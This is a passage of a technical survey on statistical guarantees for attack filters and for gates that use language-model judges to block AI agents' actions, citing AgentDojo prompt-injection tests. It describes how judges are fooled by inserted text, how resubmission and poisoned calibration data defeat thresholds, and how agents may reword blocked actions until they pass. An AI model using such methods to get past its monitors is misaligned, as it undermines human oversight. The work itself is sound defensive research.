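The operator can compute s↓ for each calibration attack and set t from these values. For new messages, the operator then needs to compute only the ordinary score. A new attack x has s↓(x) ≥ t with probability at least 1 − α, and in that case every permitted edit of x scores at least t.

Alternatively, the operator can calibrate on ordinary scores and apply the bound to each message that arrives. For an incoming message z, let s↑(z) be an upper bound on the score of every message that an attacker could have turned into z. The filter flags z if s↑(z) ≥ t. The proof has three steps:

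1. The attacker starts from an attack x that is exchangeable with the calibration attacks. By the ordinary guarantee, s(x) ≥ t with probability at least 1 − α.
2. The attacker turns x into z. Since x is one of the messages that z could have come from, s↑(z) ≥ s(x).
3. Whenever s(x) ≥ t, it follows that s↑(z) ≥ t, so the filter flags z.

The edited attack therefore gets through with probability at most α, whichever edit the attacker chooses. A high-probability guarantee also holds by the same steps, because the miss rate on edited attacks is at most the miss rate of t on unedited ones.

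The bound has to cover every input the attacker could have started from to produce the one received. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) calls this set an inverted ball. For ordinary distances, it is the same as the set of inputs the attacker could reach from the one received. But if attackers can insert words, the filter has to consider what the message would score with words deleted.

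Bounding scores at calibration takes less computation than bounding them for every incoming input, because it is done only once for each calibration attack. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reports that bounding took about half a second per image for a small network and 7.2 seconds for a larger one. At half a second each, a service that receives a million images a day would need 139 hours of computing daily to bound them all, but it could change r at any time without recalibrating.

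Most of this research concerns prediction sets (sets of plausible labels) rather than thresholds. To turn such a method into a filter, the operator calibrates it on attacks alone and flags a message when its prediction set includes the label "attack". Coverage of 90% then means that the filter misses 10% of attacks, and a method that returns every label would flag every message. Average set size doesn't correspond exactly to any measure of a filter, so the published results are useful for comparing methods but don't predict how many benign messages a filter would stop.

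### Randomized smoothing

For a large neural network, useful bounds on the score itself are hard to obtain. Randomized smoothing replaces the score with one that cannot change quickly. It adds random noise ε to the input, with each coordinate drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and averages the resulting scores:

p(x) = E[s(x + ε)].

If s lies between 0 and 1 and x̃ is within distance r of x, then

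Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − r/σ) ≤ p(x̃) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) + r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, a smoothed score of 0.90 can fall to 0.78 at most if r/σ is 0.5, and to 0.61 if r/σ is 1.

The bound follows from the overlap between two clouds of noisy inputs, one centred on x and the other on x̃. Among all score functions whose average over the cloud around x is p, the one with the lowest average around x̃ puts its high scores where the cloud around x is densest relative to the other. That region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the line from x to x̃. It has probability p in the cloud around x and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) in the cloud around x̃. The actual score function is one of those considered, so its average around x̃ is at least this second value. The argument assumes nothing about the model,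 so smoothing works for networks of any size and for models that the operator can only query.

### A 5% miss rate under attack

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) applies the bound to the final decision instead of the score. The filter adds noise once to each message, in both calibration and use, and compares the resulting score with t as usual. Let m be the probability, over the noise, that the filter misses a given attack. Because m is an average over Gaussian noise, an attacker who changes the message by a distance of at most r can raise this probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + r/σ).

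Calibration controls only the average of m over attacks, which it keeps below a nominal target α′. The curve that maps m to its raised value is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, so the average of the raised values is at most the raised value of the average. The miss rate under attack is therefore at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α′) + r/σ), and the operator can meet a target of α by calibrating at

α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

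For α = 5%, Φ⁻¹(α) is −1.645. If r/σ is 0.5, α′ is Φ(−2.145), or 1.6%. If r/σ is 1, α′ is Φ(−2.645), or about 0.41%. The marginal rule then requires at least 244 attack examples (1/α′ − 1).

| r/σ | Nominal target for a 5% miss rate under attack | Fewest attacks, marginal rule | Fewest attacks, order-statistic rule, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 62 | 186 |
| 1 | 0.41% | 244 | 732 |
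| 2 | 0.013% | about 7,500 | about 22,400 |

Perturbations increase the number of attacks needed more when the target is stricter. To keep the miss rate under attack at 1% with r/σ = 1, the marginal rule needs about 2,270 attacks, compared with 99 when there is no perturbation. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the guarantee very conservative because it assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed.

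Increasing σ reduces r/σ but also hides more of the input, so benign and attack scores overlap more. The best σ therefore depends on how well the model classifies noisy inputs, and researchers usually train the model on such inputs.

The guarantee is an average over fresh noise that the attacker cannot predict, so an attacker can break it if the noise stays fixed. If the filter draws new noise each time, an attacker can keep resubmitting, as with random tie-breaking. An attack with a 5% chance of passing on each attempt has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Averaging over many noisy copies of the input makes the decision nearly the same each time but multiplies the computation.

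### From thousands of noisy copies to one

Asaf Gendler and colleagues introduced the approach in 2021 as randomized smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). On the scale Φ⁻¹(p), an attack changes the smoothed score by at most r/σ. For a filter, this means calibrating the threshold on that scale and then lowering it by r/σ.

However, nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. RSCP estimated it from a limited number of noisy copies and made no allowance for the error. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, pointed out that this invalidated the guarantee in practice, although the method had seemed to work in tests. They treat the estimate itself as the score and use Hoeffding's inequality to limit its distance from p. With N noisy copies and a failure probability β, the allowance is

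√(log(1/β) / 2N).

The correction applies this allowance to both the original and the attacked input, and reduces the target error rate by 2β. With 1,024 copies and β = 0.1%, the allowance is 0.058 on a score that runs from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 35,000 copies of every input.

With the correction alone, the method returned every possible label in the main experiments. Yan and colleagues added two remedies. One transforms the base score so that fewer scores lie near the threshold and shifting the threshold changes fewer decisions. The other trains the model to produce smaller sets. These remedies made the label sets up to 4.36 times smaller on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories, and up to 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. When Jeary and colleagues tested the transformation, its success depended heavily on the extra sample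 used to fit it, and on CIFAR-10 the sets still contained 8.4 of the ten labels on average.

The binary certificates of Zargarbashi and Bojchevski need far fewer copies and can be applied directly to a filter. The filter counts how many noisy copies of a message score at least τ. During calibration, the operator chooses τ so that, for most attacks, at least 60% of copies reach that score. To allow for an attacker, the operator keeps τ and lowers the 60% requirement to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − r/σ). With r/σ = 0.5, the filter flags a message if at least 40% of its copies score τ or more. Earlier methods computed a bound for each calibration or test input, whereas this one needs a single calculation.

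A share of copies is also easier to estimate than an average score, because exact binomial confidence limits apply. About 150 copies were enough on CIFAR-10, where the best earlier method needed around 2,000. The correction has to cover every calibration input and every possible label, so it is large for ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. It should be smaller for a filter, which checks only the label "attack".

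The one-sample method uses only one copy and needs no correction for estimation error. On ImageNet, its sets were about as large as those from binary certificates with 64 to 128 copies. It took under three minutes to process 5,000 images with a large model, whereas binary certificates with 128 copies would have taken almost six hours. However, its sets vary more from one noise draw to the next.

The paper also tests a graded miss rate, which is closer to a filter's task. The model had to mark the pixels in street scenes that might show a car or a pedestrian, missing on average at most 15% of the pixels that did. Making this guarantee robust to changes of up to r = 0.06, with σ = 0.25, increased the marked area by about a third. For cars, it rose from 8.3% of the image to 11.0%, while actual cars covered 5.4%.

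### Bounds from the network itself

Jeary and colleagues use neural network verification instead of noise. A program takes the range of inputs that the attacker can reach and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. Some verifiers find the exact range, but they are too slow for large networks. Faster ones give a valid range that is wider than necessary. Verification works for several kinds of limit on the perturbation, including a limit on the change to each pixel. The lowest possible score can then be used directly in worst-case calibration.

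Jeary and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with r = 0.03 and a target error rate of 10%. They attacked the images with a standard search program.

| Method | Error under attack | Average number of labels, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 12.2% | 1.7 |
| Verification of each new image | 1.4% | 4.5 |
| Verification at calibration | 0.5% | 5.0 |
| Corrected RSCP | 0% | 10 |

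The attack raised the ordinary method's error by only about two percentage points, but protecting against it made the sets about two and a half times larger. Part of that increase comes from loose bounds. Some of it may also reflect attacks that the search failed to find, and the experiment can't separate the two. A filter with the same properties would miss far fewer attacks than its target allowed and stop many more benign messages than necessary.

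Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, design the model so that its score is L-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most L for each unit of distance. As with the Lévy-Prokhorov ball when ρ is zero, the operator then calibrates as usual and lowers t, here by Lr. The shift is the same for every message, so the operator can apply it at calibration or in use with the same result.

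On ImageNet, with r = 0.02 and a 10% target, this method returned 111 labels on average and took 0.012 seconds per image. CAS, a smoothing method from 2024, returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds. A set of 111 labels is still large, and the method needs a specially designed network. Massena and colleagues note that networks with attention layers generally don't have a Lipschitz constant, so the method can't be used with the transformer models behind many text filters.

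Verification and Lipschitz bounds have so far worked at distances around 0.02 or 0.03, about a tenth of those in the smoothing experiments. The one-sample method gave smaller sets than both at these short distances too, but part of its advantage may come from using a large vision model.

Massena and colleagues also show how to audit an ordinary threshold without making it stricter. The operator takes a separate sample of attacks and counts, for each distance r, how many could fall below t. Binomial limits on these counts give a bound on the miss rate that holds at every distance at once, with probability 1 − δ. The sample has to be separate from the one used for calibration. Massena and colleagues found that an earlier theorem by Gendler and colleagues was incorrect because it reused the calibration sample for this step, which is a form of overfitting.

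Making the bound hold for every distance loosens it relatively little. Suppose 20 of 1,000 audited attacks could fall below t at a given distance. With δ at 5%, the upper bound on the miss rate is 2.9% if the operator chose that distance beforehand, and about 4.4% if the bound must hold for all distances. The second bound suits an operator who cannot say how far attackers will perturb an input, though it only measures the classifier's weakness and does not reduce it.

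### Random changes instead of chosen ones

A weaker guarantee is much easier to achieve. *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (Ghosh, Shi and colleagues, 2023) draws the perturbation at random from a known distribution and bounds the error averaged over inputs and perturbations together. The worst-case guarantee instead bounds the probability that at least one allowed perturbation of an input causes an error. If an attack has 100 equally likely variants and one passes the filter, the attack counts as 1% of an error under the weaker guarantee and as a full error under the worst-case one.

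The method takes a quantile of quantiles. For a target miss rate of 10%, an operator might first record the score that 94.7% of each calibration attack's random variants meet or exceed. The operator then sets t so that 95% of attacks have a recorded score of at least t. Since 0.947 × 0.95 is about 0.90, the filter catches at least about 90% of randomly perturbed attacks, apart from sampling error. The method works with any model and doesn't need a certified bound.

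The difference between the guarantees grows with the size of the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the score changes at a constant rate in one direction, a random change to the image typically moves it about 388 times less than the worst change of the same length, because 388 is the square root of 150,528. The weaker guarantee is therefore suitable for camera noise or transmission errors, but not for attacks, because an attacker will look for the rare direction that has little effect on the average.

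### Proxy certificates

More recently, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tries to avoid the computation needed to certify every input. It starts from a standard certificate that uses 1,950 noisy copies of an input to prove that no change within distance r alters the model's prediction. It replaces this certificate with a proxy, which approves an input if the model's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a cut-off λ. The method runs the full certificate only on a calibration sample of 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs. Conformal risk control then sets λ so that the proxy approves a prediction that an attacker has changed for at most 5% of inputs on average.

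On ImageNet with r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the full certificate covered 70.1% of images and the proxy approved 56.1%, with a measured risk of 2.3%. The proxy cut certification from 1,950 runs of the model to one, and the total from 2,000 runs to 51, because prediction still used 50 noisy copies. If the operator sends the images that the proxy rejects to the full certificate, the system covers as many images as the full certificate alone but needs 829 runs on average.

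The savings shrink as r grows. At r = 0.5, the full certificate covered 54.7% of images and the proxy 29.0%. At r = 0.75, the table has no result for the proxy, probably because the calibration sample was too small. With σ = 0.5, r/σ is then 1.5, and by the formula above a 5% target needs about 1,200 examples. A variant that uses up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image avoids part of this loss, and covered 38.9% at r = 0.75 with a larger model. A test on news articles, in which the attacker inserted words, showed the same decline as the attacker's budget grew.

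In a message filter, a proxy could decide which messages pass without a resource-intensive check. The operator would have to calibrate it on attacks alone, because the published bound limits false approvals as a share of all inputs, and attacks are rare. The proxy also checks only whether the prediction has changed, so it can validly approve an attack that the filter would have missed without any edit. The bound on approved attacks is therefore the ordinary miss rate plus the false approval rate.

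### Text and images together

Some filters judge a text and an image together, because the two can be harmless separately but harmful in combination, as in a meme. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the image, randomly replaces tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and derives one bound for an attacker who changes both. Separate bounds would not be valid, because two changes that are each too small to alter the decision may alter it together.

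The proof again requires finding the function with the lowest average under attack. With text alone, noisy inputs fall into groups whose members are equally informative about whether an attack took place, and the worst function may have to split a group. Adding continuous image noise breaks these ties, so the calculation reduces to finding a single cut-off.

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for text and images, using memes whose image and text were unsafe only in combination. The smoothed filter flags an input if a noisy copy of it has more than a 0.0046% chance, or about one in 22,000, of being judged unsafe. Such a low threshold makes it hard for attackers to get an unsafe input past the filter, but a benign input can also be flagged if the filter misjudges just a few noisy copies. Among the 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the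 average certified distance for the image was 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token to the end of the text, and 3.99 when only the image could change.

Text was harder to protect. When attackers could replace tokens anywhere, the combined certificate covered 0.33 replacements on average, so at least two thirds of the examples had no guarantee against even one replacement. Certification took about 500 seconds per input by default, and a faster version with weaker guarantees took 44 seconds.

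These certificates apply to individual inputs and do not bound the miss rate over a population of attacks. To bound that rate, an operator would compute the worst-case smoothed score of each calibration attack and set the threshold from those scores, as described at the start.

### What a ball contains

The usual distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. For an image with 150,528 values, a ball of radius 0.5 allows every value to change by about a third of one brightness level on the usual 256-level scale, or a single value to change by half of the full range. Nobody would notice either change. The verification test on CIFAR-10 covered smaller changes. At r = 0.03, an attacker could change at most 58 of an image's 3,072 values by one level each.

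Many easy edits move an image far outside these balls, so a guarantee for r = 0.5 doesn't protect against them. Brightening the whole image by a tenth of the range moves it a distance of 39. A sticker that covers 1% of the image and changes the values there by half the range moves it 19. Cropping or rotating an image can move it even further, though a viewer sees the same content.

The guarantees also assume that the attacker starts with an attack from the calibration distribution and makes a small change to it. They do not cover an attacker who invents a new scam, so the bounds for shifts between distributions apply in that case.

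Distance works even less well for text. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and it is easy to define a ball around that list, but attackers can only type real words. A small ball may contain no other word, so that the guarantee covers only changes nobody can make, while a larger ball may include unrelated words along with synonyms.

The number of changed words doesn't measure how much the meaning changes either. "Your parcel is on hold until you pay the fee" and "There is an outstanding charge on today's delivery" share few words but can be used for the same scam. But adding "Never" to "Pay a fee to release your parcel" turns a scam message into a warning. If the guarantee covers every one-word insertion into the scam message, the filter has to flag the warning too.

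## What can be guaranteed when the attack is limited by a list or a budget?

Distances between messages describe text attacks poorly. An operator can instead limit the attack class by listing the methods that attackers are known to use, or by capping the amount of tampering, such as the number of words added to a document or the number of false examples in the calibration sample.

### A list of known methods

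Suppose an operator knows K ways of disguising a harmful message, such as misspelling its key words or translating it, and has a separate calibration sample for each. The order-statistic rule gives each method k its own threshold t_k, with target α and failure probability δ/K. The filter uses the lowest of these thresholds, t, which is the strictest, and flags every message that scores t or more. The miss rate then stays within α for every mixture of the K methods:

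1. Each calibration fails with probability at most δ/K, so the chance that any of the K fails is at most δ.
2. Lowering a threshold never adds misses. If no calibration fails, Miss_k(t) ≤ Miss_k(t_k) ≤ α for every method k.
3. If attackers use method k for a share π_k of their messages, the overall miss rate is the sum of π_k × Miss_k(t). The shares add up to 1, so the sum is at most α.

The calibration does not use the shares, so the guarantee holds even if attackers choose them after learning t and put all their traffic into the method that the filter catches least often.

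Dividing δ by K is unnecessary. The hardest method is the one whose miss rate reaches α at the lowest threshold. The filter's t is never above the threshold calibrated for the hardest method, so t can be too high only if that one calibration fails. Each method can therefore use the full δ. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the equivalent result for p-values, that the largest of several p-values is a valid test of whether any of the error rates exceeds its limit. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a short, similar proof. With ten methods and both α and δ at 5%, the operator needs at least 59 examples of each method instead of 104. The division is still needed if the operator wants to rely on all K separate thresholds at once.

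Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, prove the marginal version for prediction sets. They calibrate a set for each source at level α and show that the union of these sets meets the target for any fixed mixture of the sources. Each source may have its own score function, so a filter could run one detector per attack method and flag a message when any of them does. The miss rate needs no correction, but every false positive from any detector is also a false positive for the filter.

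A single attack method that is hard to detect can make the filter flag many more benign messages. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, benign scores averaged 0 and attack scores averaged 4. A threshold with a 5% miss rate flagged 0.9% of benign messages. If the list also includes a method whose scores average only 2.5, the filter has to flag 19.6% of them. Yang and Jin reduce this kind of problem by training one score for all sources, with more weight on those that are hardest to cover. In their tests on satellite images and medical data, the resulting sets were much smaller than a plain union and often nearly as small as those for a single source.

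### Method K + 1

The proof does not cover a method that is missing from the list. The K samples can be identical whether the filter catches all messages made with that method or none of them. If a fifth of attacks use it, a 1% bound on the overall miss rate rises to 20.8%.

Applying two listed methods to the same message can also produce an unlisted method. This differs from a mixture, where each message comes from only one method. A message that is both translated and misspelled may score lower than anything in either sample, even if the filter catches nearly all messages that are only translated or only misspelled.

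Some methods allow more than mixtures. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) covers test inputs in any proportions, as long as none fall in regions where every source has zero probability. The paper treats this condition as necessary for an informative distribution-free guarantee, and an attack method unlike any in the sources is likely to violate it.

### Attack methods as exchangeable units

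To guarantee anything about a new attack method, the operator has to assume some connection between it and the old ones. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, assume hierarchical exchangeability, which means that whole groups are exchangeable with one another and so are the examples within each group. In their example, the groups are classrooms, and the task is to predict a test score for a child from a new classroom. Here the groups are attack methods.

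If ten known methods and one new one are exchangeable, the scores of eleven messages, one drawn at random from each method, are exchangeable too. The new message then has the lowest score with probability 1/11. A threshold at the lowest score in the whole calibration sample therefore catches the new message at least 10 times in 11, or 90.9% of the time. This bound is exact if all messages from the same method have the same score and no two methods share a score, so more messages per method would not improve it.

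Lee and colleagues' method, hierarchical conformal prediction, extends this to other targets. In a filter, it takes the highest t for which

(sum over the K methods of the share of messages scoring below t + 1) / (K + 1) ≤ α.

This is conformal risk control with each method treated as one example. With ten methods and a 20% target, the missed shares can add up to at most 1.2, so the filter could miss one known method completely and a fifth of the attacks from another. With ten methods and a target below 9.1%, no threshold qualifies and the filter has to flag everything. A 5% target requires at least 19 methods, and a 1% target requires at least 99.

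The extra 1 in the formula stands for the unseen method, and it matters when there are few groups. In a simulation with ten calibration groups and a target error of 20%, Lee and colleagues found an average error of 14.5% with the extra term and 23.4% without it. With 50 calibration groups, the averages were 18.7% with it and 20.5% without it.

A 9.1% miss rate averaged over methods could mean that the filter misses a few messages from every new method, or that it misses every message from one new method in eleven. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) distinguish these cases in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* by calibrating each group separately, then taking a quantile of the resulting thresholds. With ten attack methods, an operator can set a threshold for each at a 5% miss rate and use the lowest. With probability at least 10/11, the filter then catches at least 95% of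 the messages in a sample from a new method. The messages within a method don't have to be independent, which suits campaigns that consist largely of near-copies.

That probability is over the random draw of both the ten known methods and the new one. To get a high-probability guarantee for the threshold actually chosen, an operator can apply the order-statistic rule to methods instead of messages, provided the methods are independent draws from one population. With ten methods, the operator can say only with 95% confidence that at most 26% of future methods would get more than about 5% of their messages past the filter.

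Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, show how to use a few examples of the new attack method if they arrive before the operator has to act. Their procedure picks a known group at random, assigns the new group the same total size, and removes the chosen group from the calibration data. It then gives the new group's missing examples the worst possible score. Half of the new examples are used to adapt the score and the other half for calibration.

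This does little to lower the smallest usable target at first. With ten known methods of 100 messages each and ten examples of the new method, the formula gives a target of 9.5%, slightly higher than before. With 50 new examples, it falls to 6.7%. Early on, any improvement has to come from the adapted score.

### Do new methods arise as the old ones did?

Exchangeability is a strong assumption about attackers, who often develop new methods because filters have begun to catch the old ones. An operator's list also contains only methods that somebody has already noticed. The filter's developers must also not have trained it on the methods used for calibration, because it would then detect those better than new ones. Lee and colleagues therefore divide whole groups between training and calibration, so an operator with 20 known methods may have only ten left for calibration.

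What counts as a separate method also matters. Splitting each of ten methods into five minor variants would lower the smallest usable target from 9.1% to 2.0% without adding any information about the next method. Variants of the same method resemble each other more than they resemble a new method, so they are not exchangeable with it.

The order in which attack methods appeared gives a rough check on whether attackers are adapting. If eleven methods are exchangeable, the chance that each of the last three was harder to catch than all earlier ones is 1/9 × 1/10 × 1/11, or about 0.1%, so such a run would be good evidence of adaptation. With so few methods, though, the absence of a run is only weak evidence that attackers are not adapting.

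### A budget for editing what a judge reads

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies AI agents that send emails, move money and edit files. A gate allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. Ordinary software can enforce some rules exactly, such as a daily spending cap. For other rules, such as a ban on revealing personal data in emails, the gate relies on a judge, usually a language model, that scores the proposed action. The gate blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold t.

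An agent may take up to H actions in one task, and a single missed violation makes the whole episode unsafe. Let α be the accepted share of unsafe episodes (δ in Ray). The operator calibrates the threshold t on violating actions so that the marginal miss rate per action is at most α/H. The chance of at least one miss is no greater than the sum of the chances at each step, so on average at most a share α of episodes are unsafe. This holds even if every proposed action is a violation and the misses are dependent.

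With H = 20 actions per episode and a 5% target, the miss rate per action must be at most 5%/20 = 0.25%, which requires at least 399 violating examples. In a simulation with 20 steps and normally distributed scores, targets of 1%, 5% and 10% gave unsafe rates of 0.98%, 4.86% and 9.51%. Ray also shows that calibrating on whole episodes removes the division by H, which reduces the minimum to 19 episodes. But the episodes seen in deployment must then be exchangeable with those in the calibration sample, so the bound depends on how often violations occur.

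Next, Ray allows an attacker to change the text that the judge reads, for example by inserting at most ρ tokens into a document. The attacker knows the scoring function and the threshold but cannot change the action itself. Let η be the most that such an edit can raise the miss rate per action at any threshold. Each step then has a miss rate of at most α/H + η, so the share of unsafe episodes is at most

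α + Hη.

With H = 20 and α = 5%, the bound is 25% when η = 1%. When η = 5%, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The operator can restore the original bound on unsafe episodes by calibrating each action to a stricter target, α/H − η, because the attacker can then raise the error rate to at most α/H. This works only if η is below α/H, which is 0.25% in this example. If η were 0.2%, the operator would have to calibrate at 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 violating examples.

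The operator also needs a proven upper bound on η. Trying out edits gives only a lower bound, the largest rise found, and Ray lists how to verify η for rewordings as an open problem.

Because η has to cover every threshold, it can be far larger than the rise in the miss rate at the threshold in use. Suppose the scores of violating actions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an edit can lower any score by 0.1. In the middle of the distribution, this raises the miss rate by 4 percentage points, so η is 4% and the repair is impossible. At a threshold with a 0.25% miss rate, the same edit raises the miss rate only to 0.34%. If the operator can prove that no edit lowers a score by more than 0.1, lowering t by 0.1 preserves the guarantee with a much smaller increase in flagged actions, as with the norm-bounded certificates.

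### Ray's tests of 23 judges

Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 items from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The items were 97 ordinary user instructions and 35 instructions that an attacker wants the agent to follow. The judges included open and closed language models and dedicated safety classifiers.

Ray calibrated the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half, over 500 random splits. With a 5% target for a single action, every judge's threshold blocked everything, because the calibration half had too few violations. The smallest target that the marginal rule supports is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of violations used for calibration. Half of the 35 violations is 17 or 18, which gives a minimum of 5.6% or 5.3%. Both exceed 5%, so even a perfect judge would have had to block every action.

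At a 10% target for missed violations, the rule could use the lowest violation score as the threshold. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, then missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of benign instructions. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4%, so the test data were not enough to confirm that it met the target.

The items were bare instructions, without the context a judge would normally see. In a separate test with context, Ray paired identical tool calls, one instructed by the user and the other by an untrusted source. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call a higher score in 116 of 123 pairs. One with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and scored the two calls equally in the rest.

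To test the effect of editing, Ray inserted the same 16-token text into all 35 violations and kept t at 0.5. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. The other three judges showed changes compatible with no effect, and two of these judges, both Claude models, missed slightly fewer violations after the insertion.

This was a single text chosen in advance, so a determined attacker could probably do better. Ray notes that a test at one threshold cannot establish η, but it can rule out small values, because η is at least as large as the rise at any threshold. For seven of the eight affected judges, the lower end of the confidence interval for the rise is at least 16 points. If the items are representative, the repair cannot be used for those judges at any target up to about 15%, even for a single action. A threshold calibrated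 on worst-case scores might still work.

### When blocking changes what the agent does next

An agent whose action is blocked may stop, try another route or propose a new violation. Ray proves that scores and records from runs without a gate are not enough to tell which it will do. The proof compares two systems that behave identically when the gate allows the first action. If the gate blocks it, one system moves on safely and the other may propose another violation. What it takes to prevent every violation therefore differs between the two systems, even though they produce the same data without a gate.

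Ray ran an agent with 7 billion parameters through 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, t = 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, t = 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge's gate stopped most attacks, but it blocked 78% of calls, and blocking that many at random would also stop many attacks. On the 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded with or without a gate, but the smaller judge's gate cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The reduction with the larger judge was not statistically significant.

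Ray then reran the 389 episodes from the three task groups where attacks had sometimes worked, and compared each episode with and without a gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking redirected the agent.

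Some of these differences may be noise. Without a gate, successful attacks fell from 45 in the first run of these episodes to 38 in the second, although nothing had been changed on purpose. In the first run, the larger judge blocked no calls in the travel tasks, yet successful attacks there went from 8 to 9. Repeating the same condition and pairing the episodes would show how many differences arise without blocking.

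The certificate can also fail if an agent rewords a blocked action until it passes. The bound on unsafe episodes allows steps to depend on each other, but it requires violations proposed after a block to be exchangeable with the calibration violations, and these reworded actions are not. An operator can instead fix t and test the complete system with the gate running. If the 949 episodes had been independent and t had been chosen beforehand, 4 successful attacks would put the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. But the benchmark reuses tasks and attacks, so the episodes are not independent.

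A gate that uses earlier decisions can block fewer harmless actions than a fixed threshold at the same unsafe rate. In a two-step model that Ray solved exactly, with the unsafe rate held at 5%, a single threshold blocked an average of 1.14 harmless actions per episode, a rule that used the current score and step blocked 0.86, and a rule that used the full history blocked 0.55.

### False examples in the calibration sample

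The operator can also set a budget for tampering with the calibration data. Suppose an attacker may replace up to m of the n benign calibration scores after seeing all of them. If the order-statistic rule chooses the k-th lowest score on clean data, the operator uses the (k + m)-th lowest score of the corrupted sample. At least k + m scores are at or below that threshold, and the attacker supplied at most m of them, so at least k are genuine. The threshold is therefore no lower than the k-th lowest score in the clean sample, and the original bound on the false positive rate holds with the same δ.

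With n = 1,000, α = 1% and δ = 5%, k is 996, so the operator can tolerate m = 4 replaced scores by moving the threshold t to the highest score. Without this correction, an attacker who replaced the four highest scores with low ones would raise the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds 1% from 2.9% to 33%. With 10,000 benign messages, the uncorrected rule leaves 83 scores above t, so the operator can tolerate up to 83 replacements. The share of scores that can be replaced approaches α as the sample grows but never reaches it.

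The correction protects only the false positive rate. If t is the highest score in the sample, an attacker can plant one extremely high score and get nearly every attack through. To keep t within the range of the genuine scores, k + 2m must be at most n, which allows only two replacements in the sample of 1,000.

To bound the miss rate, the operator moves t down by m ranks in the attack sample. With 1,000 attacks and the same α and δ, the rule uses the fifth-lowest score, so it again tolerates four replacements. This sample is easier to corrupt because attackers write its messages. They can send many crude attacks that score high, which raises t and lets subtler attacks through.

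When organisations pool data, one dishonest participant can exceed such small budgets. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes participants who report false scores, either near zero to lower the threshold or at the maximum to raise it. If ten banks each contribute 100 benign scores, one dishonest bank controls 100 of the 1,000. The operator can still move the threshold up 100 ranks, but the sample then cannot guarantee a false positive rate below about 12%.

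### Accidental contamination

Benign samples often contain a few unnoticed attacks. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) found in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that this usually makes the filter too lenient rather than raising its false positive rate. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 50 unnoticed attacks, all scoring higher than the benign messages. With a 1% target, the marginal rule puts t at the 991st lowest score, which belongs to an attack. The false positive rate is then at most about 0.1%, but the filter misses about 80% of similar attacks, even though the score separates the two classes perfectly.

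Contamination can slightly raise the false positive rate if the unnoticed attacks score low. By Bashari and colleagues' formula, 50 low-scoring attacks in a sample of 1,000 raise the bound from 1% to 1.05%. An attacker who can also delete genuine high scores raises the rate more.

Bashari and colleagues have people label the highest-scoring examples, perhaps 50 of them, and then remove only the attacks. Removing all of these examples would lower t too far, because some are benign messages. In their experiments, the method improved detection, most of all when the target was strict and the sample contained few attacks, and it kept the false positive rate under control.

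### Splitting the data to limit each false example

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) considers an attacker who can insert, delete or relabel examples in both the training and calibration data. The method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and bases the score on the classifiers' votes. It also splits the calibration data, computes a prediction set from each part, and combines the sets by a vote. Each false example affects only one part, so an attacker has to corrupt several parts to change a decision. The paper's certificates show how many changes a particular decision can withstand.

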